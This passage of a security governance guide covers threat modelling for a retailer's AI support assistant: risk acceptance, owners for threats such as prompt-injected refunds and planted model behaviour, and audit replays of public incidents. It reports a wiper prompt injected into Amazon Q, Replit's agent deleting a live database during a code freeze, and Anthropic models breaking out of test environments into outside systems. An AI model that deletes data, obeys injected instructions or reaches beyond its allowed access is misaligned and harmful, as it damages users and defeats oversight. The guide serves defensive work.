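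### Who can accept a risk, and for how long

ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls. The closest it comes to risk acceptance is a rule for models or components that lack good documentation or security. Operators that choose to use one must justify the decision in writing, assess the risk, add controls and share the document with end-users. The standard doesn't specify who may accept a remaining risk or when the acceptance ends, so the retailer has to set its own rule. One possible rule follows, with illustrative periods.

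| Residual risk | Who approves | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | Chief operating officer, with written advice from the security team | 30 days |
| Middle level | The director whose department would bear the loss | 90 days |
| Low level | Product manager | 12 months |

The person who approves accepting a risk should be someone who would have to answer for the harm. A product manager under pressure to launch has a reason to accept a risk that another department would pay for. The finding's owner shouldn't approve the acceptance either, because accepting the risk would excuse them from further work.

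Most of the harm from T2 and T3 would fall on customers, who have no say in whether a director accepts the risk. For these findings, the retailer could also require approval from its head of privacy or customer protection, whatever the size of the loss.

An expiry date does little if nothing happens when it passes. The record should therefore name a safer setting that takes effect unless someone renews the decision. It also needs conditions for reopening it early, in terms that a person or program can check. "If the risk changes" is too vague. For T1, after the daily cap has brought it down to the middle level, the record might read:

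> The assistant may pay up to $9,000 in undeserved refunds in any 24 hours before an employee has to approve more. The director of customer service accepts this risk until the 30-day review. The decision reopens sooner if anyone changes the model, the prompt or the refund tool, if the hourly alert goes off twice in a week, or if undeserved refunds exceed $1,000 in a week. If nobody renews the decision, every refund will need an employee's approval.

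At about 150 refunds a day and 30 seconds each, the fallback would take employees about 75 minutes a day. A fallback that shut down the whole assistant would be so disruptive that managers would probably renew the acceptance without reading it.

Renewing an acceptance should require new evidence, such as the month's refund figures and the results of the repeated tests. A second renewal could go to an approver one level up, who would have to ask why a temporary arrangement has lasted so long.

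### Where T1 to T5 go

The table applies these rules to the five threats. The job titles are examples, and in a small company one person may hold several of them.

| Threat | Control and who can change it | Accountable person | Supplier's part | When the ticket closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: refund by e-mail | Refund check (assistant's engineers); caps (payments engineers) | Assistant's engineering lead | Optional report if one text fools the model repeatedly | The check and caps pass their tests, and the director accepts the remaining loss |
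| T2: leaked order | Lookup limited to the matched account (assistant's engineers) | Assistant's engineering lead | None | The tool rejects every test request for another customer's order |
| T3: altered help article | Publishing rights and second approval (content team); phone-number check (assistant's engineers) | Head of help content | None | One login can no longer publish a new phone number, and the service holds back a reply with a false one |
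| T4: planted behaviour | Refund check and caps, as for T1; choice of model (contract manager) | Assistant's engineering lead for the limit, contract manager for the supplier | Questions about data screening and notice of changes; a report if a trigger appears | The limit passes its test; the acceptance reopens with each new model version |
| T5: misstated policy | Refund check (assistant's engineers); policy text (customer service) | Head of customer service | Feedback on quality, if the supplier takes it | The check passes and the rate of wrong answers stays below an agreed figure |

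T4 has two accountable people because it is split into two tickets. The contract manager's ticket may never produce more than a polite letter, so closing that ticket alone shouldn't count as resolving the finding.

T5 goes to the head of customer service because that person can set the policy, decide how clearly the articles explain it and choose what to offer a customer who relied on a wrong answer. The security team still has to keep T5 in the same tracking system as the other findings. If the team moved it to a separate list of quality complaints, the release decision could go ahead without anyone looking at T5.

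### A central team or product teams

A company could instead give every AI finding to a central AI security team. People who understand both models and security are scarce, and a central team lets several products share them. The team can also rate findings consistently, notice when several tickets describe the same gateway, and maintain a single relationship with each supplier.

The central team's weakness is that it usually can't change the products. It would nominally own T1 but would have to ask the assistant's engineers for the check and the payments engineers for the cap. Vintz describes security staff as already being in this position. As more products arrived, the team's requests to other teams would grow faster than it could follow them up.

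Whoever sets a control needs someone else to test it, even when a security team has both the duty and the means to do the job. Vintz describes a large financial institution whose internal AI assistant let thousands of employees retrieve documents they weren't supposed to see. The cause was a setting that the security team had got wrong. ITPro doesn't name the institution, so outsiders can't check the story.

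Product teams can change their own code and know what an odd refund looks like. But they have launch dates to meet, and they may rate their own findings as less serious than they are. Different teams may also solve the same problem in different ways, and no team has an obvious reason to look after a shared platform.

The surveys record who leads but not whose findings get fixed, so they don't settle the choice. Cobalt reports that organisations with continuous, integrated testing programmes are 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as those that test mainly for compliance or ad hoc. But either arrangement could include such a programme, and better-funded companies may be more likely both to test continuously and to fix things quickly.

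For the retailer, ownership by product teams makes more sense, because nearly every control in the table is either in a product team's code or run by another department. Its three security engineers should keep the jobs that product teams would do badly: checking the ratings, testing the controls, helping write the technical part of supplier reports, and refusing to close a ticket that lacks a test result or a valid acceptance. If the company built the shared gateway, it would also need a platform team with the time and authority to fix it, because the three security engineers couldn't take that on as well.

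## Where the combined process fails and how to check it

The retailer could complete every step, from the intake form to the signed risk acceptance, and still release an assistant with a threat that nobody examined. Each team's records may be complete and correct on their own, so an auditor has to compare them with each other and with the live system.

### Two reviews that rely on each other

Many companies now have an AI governance board as well as a security review. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found that companies increasingly set up such boards to turn ethical principles into working requirements. Security staff often have duties in both governance and security review. In a survey of 536 practitioners by SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, 76% had a governance role for their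 company's AI, but more than half reported no formal audit framework to support it. Security vendors helped sponsor the survey.

Suppose the security engineers reviewing the retailer's support assistant skip the question about bias because they think fairness is the board's job. The board then approves the assistant because it passed the security review. Nobody has checked whether customers who write in poor English get worse treatment.

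An auditor can find this gap by choosing one topic and asking both groups for a dated test result that names the product version. If each group sends the other's approval instead, neither has tested it. The best topics are those that either group could be responsible for, such as bias, misstated policies (T5) and the provider's training data (T4).

### A complete checklist and an unchanged design

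A team in a hurry can answer all eight questions on the working list without changing anything in the product. Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners fear their work on responsible AI is becoming a "check-the-box" exercise because they lack time and staff.

Making the review compulsory may not help. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) quotes a security specialist who expects that, under compliance requirements, people "will just not write stuff down anymore".

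The main sign that the process is failing is that reviews leave the diagram and requirements unchanged in one product after another. Other signs are identical answers for different products and a dozen tickets closed on the afternoon before launch.

A single review that leaves the design unchanged proves little, since the team may have built the product well. Verreydt and colleagues note that an analysis with no findings often produces a minimal report, which can leave people thinking the analysis was a waste of money. They suggest telling the team that its controls worked. A useful report would also list what the reviewers tried, so an auditor could repeat one of the attempts.

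### An old review of a changed system

The retailer's nightly comparison opens a ticket when the live assistant differs from the approved version, but somebody still has to act on the ticket. An auditor can look for tickets that someone closed without an explanation, or for differences that have no ticket, such as a live voucher tool that is missing from the approved diagram.

A threat model can have a recent date without having been properly reviewed. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021) reports interviews with 11 experts on systems that combine software with physical equipment, such as cars. Eight had some way of keeping threat models current, but some of the experts updated them only as a formality, to get a system through to the next phase of development. The auditor should therefore check whether the updated model mentions what changed, and treat an identical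 list of threats under a new date as a bad sign.

### Systems outside every product review

Test environments, engineers' coding assistants and one-off scripts often go unreviewed because nobody thinks of them as products. For example, the retailer reruns 300 test e-mails on a copy of the assistant after each change. If that copy has the live refund key, a failed test could issue a real refund.

The retailer can also find these systems by checking its list of access keys. For every key that can reach the order database, the payment service or the model provider, someone should be able to name the system that uses it and the review that covered that system. Outgoing traffic from a test network that should have none is another sign of such a system.

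### Studies of how teams threat-model AI products

Few researchers have studied this directly. The closest study, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), covers only one system at one small or medium-sized company. The system reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports for them. The researchers applied three published threat-modelling methods to its AI parts, then compared the results with OWASP's ten LLM risks, one of which didn't apply.

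All three methods found disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning and unbounded consumption, and two found prompt injection. None found excessive agency, misinformation, supply-chain weaknesses, improper output handling or system prompt leakage. A team could therefore complete one of these methods and still miss the weakness that makes T1 (the refund by e-mail) and T2 (the leaked order) so damaging.

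The study covered only the AI parts and the data flowing in and out of them, which may explain some of the gaps. The three methods it tested date from 2024, so it doesn't include newer ones such as PHANTOM-B or MAESTRO.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software. They also wanted templates, short training sessions, a connection to their ticketing system and clear ownership. None of them had applied the methods, so their answers are first impressions.

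Between August 2022 and February 2023, Verreydt and colleagues interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large Dutch organisations about threat modelling in general. Follow-up on findings was mostly ad hoc and usually left to the development team, and penetration tests tended to find the same problems again. Incident responders rarely attended threat-modelling sessions, although two participants thought they would be particularly useful there. The study wasn't about AI, and developers might describe the same sessions differently.

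Other interviews suggest that many people who build AI lack the background for this work. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 28 organisations in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders didn't have the skills to secure their systems. It also cites interviews with 72 participants that found low awareness of security and privacy threats.

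Nearly all of this evidence comes from what people told researchers about their work. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, while three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. A company will have to test its own process to know whether it works.

### The replay check

One inexpensive test is to replay a public incident against the company's own process. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) recommends updating a threat model when a prominent incident reveals a new tactic, even in another company's product, and asking, "Could this kind of attack work against us?" The replay check also asks where the process would have caught the problem and who would have heard about it:

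1. Write down the cause of the incident in a sentence or two, from a first-hand account if there is one.
2. Find the equivalent part of the company's own systems.
3. Go through intake, design review, testing, release and re-review. At each stage, look for a question, test or alert that would have exposed the cause and that already existed when the incident became public.
4. Name the person who would have received the finding, and ask whether they could have fixed it.

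People who know how an incident ended tend to think they would have seen it coming, so "we would have noticed" doesn't count as evidence that the review would have caught it. A stricter test is to give the old diagram and intake form to an engineer who hasn't heard of the incident and see whether they raise its cause as a risk.

### Amazon's coding extension

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers add to their code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the extension's build configuration had inappropriate permissions. An outsider used the token to add malicious code to the public repository, and a release automatically included the code.

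The code contained instructions for the assistant to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). AWS says that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that no customer's systems changed. The error suggests that no release test had run the code.

The affected version came out on 17 July 2025. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) puts the extension's total installations, across all versions, at more than 964,000. Amazon began investigating on 23 July, after outside researchers raised the alarm, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025).

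The retailer's equivalent is the build service that deploys new versions of the assistant. The intake form has no question about it, and none of the nine data flows in the team's table includes it, so the design review would have missed a build key with too many permissions. The 300 test e-mails might not have helped either, because the team reruns them only when it knows something has changed.

The nightly comparison of the live system prompt with the approved one could have caught an added instruction, up to a day late. It would have failed if the attacker could also change the approved copy, or had hidden the instruction elsewhere in the code. The ticket it opened would also have been assigned to no one. The retailer should add the build service to the diagram, assign the finding about the build service's key to the engineer who runs that service, and send the nightly alerts to the assistant's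 engineering lead.

### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software for users, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a company founder who was trying out the service. It did this during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The Stack and NDTV quote the first-hand accounts, which are posts on X by Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Masad wrote that an agent working in development had deleted live data, which "should never be possible".

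Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. Those changes suggest the cause was the agent's access to live data from a development task, which the freeze evidently hadn't removed. An instruction to change nothing, like a refund limit written only in the prompt, works only if the agent follows it.

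The design review would have caught most of this in the support assistant. The data-flow table shows that the assistant's account for the order database is read-only, so the model couldn't delete orders by mistake. But the draft's memory key can write to every customer's summary, and one faulty update could overwrite them all. That finding would go to the assistant's engineering lead, who could limit each conversation to one customer's record.

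The result is worse for a coding agent that the retailer's own engineers use. The agent may run with an engineer's login, which may be able to change the live order database. The intake form is for products, so nobody would have filled it in for this agent or received the finding. The head of engineering could take responsibility for the finding, because that person can require separate logins for development work.

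The retailer should also practise restoring its databases without relying on an agent's account of what is possible. In Lemkin's case, the agent's replies led him to think a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually.

### Anthropic's test environments

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the company's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, in an environment supplied by an outside partner, Irregular. Because the two companies misunderstood each other, the environment was connected to the internet, and neither knew.

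Anthropic says the companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by testing every route to the internet before starting, monitoring the logs in real time and reviewing the test records more thoroughly. It also concludes that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. This is Anthropic's own account, and it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI.

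The retailer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Its deep review brings in outside testers, who may run a copy of the assistant on their own servers. The retailer might assume the testers have disconnected the copy from the payment service, while the testers assume they received a dummy key.

The retailer's process would not have caught this, because every stage examines the product rather than the test setup. The payments engineers control the key and someone else manages the testers' contract, so it would not have been obvious whom to tell. The retailer could make one of its security engineers responsible for checking the test setup. Before each test, that engineer would try to issue a refund and send an outside e-mail from the copy, then record that both attempts had failed.

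A written assurance from the testing company would be weaker evidence. Some of the 15 people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said they couldn't assure clients that their AI systems were secure because their own vendors had given them no such assurance.

Anthropic found the incidents through something close to a replay check. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and had found the three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. A replay should therefore include a search of the company's logs for signs that the same thing has already happened there.

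### Measures and how people can game them

A few numbers can help the retailer notice these failures between audits, but people can improve each number without making the product safer.

| Measure | How someone could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings that changed a design | Leave out findings that are unlikely to lead to a change, or count a reworded prompt as a design change | Publish the total number of findings, and count only changes that a tester can confirm |
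| Age of open findings, by owner | Close an old ticket and open a new one, or accept the risk to get it off the list | Keep the original date, and report accepted risks separately |
| Incidents that matched no recorded threat | Write threats so vaguely that anything matches, or call an incident a quality complaint | Have someone outside the team compare the cause, entry point and harm |
| Share of live AI systems that match their last review | Leave unreviewed systems out of the inventory | Build the inventory from keys and invoices |
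| Share of replays in which a named person would have received the finding | Choose easy incidents | Let an auditor choose them |

If the assistant's team records 40 findings in a year and ten of them change the design, the share is 25%. If the team had recorded only 20 findings, including the same ten, the share would have been 50% but the product would have been the same. A very high share could also mean reviews start too late, after teams have made mistakes that earlier advice would have prevented.

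The retailer should report the age of each owner's oldest finding as well as the median age. If an owner has nine findings that are a week old and one that is 400 days old, the median is seven days, which hides the one that needs attention. A long delay isn't always the owner's fault, so the figure shouldn't automatically count against them.

Incidents that matched no recorded threat are the most direct evidence that a threat model is incomplete. But the retailer may have only two or three incidents a year, too few to show a trend, so it should replay each one instead of scoring them. A year without incidents may only mean that nobody noticed any. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the activity in their own systems.

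Linking these measures to pay or promotion would give people a stronger reason to game them. But Deng and colleagues cite studies in which some employees kept up the laborious task of documentation because doing it well was part of their performance targets. The retailer could set a target for completing replays on time, but not for how many replays the process passes, because a team that expects a penalty for failing has reason to choose a generous answer.
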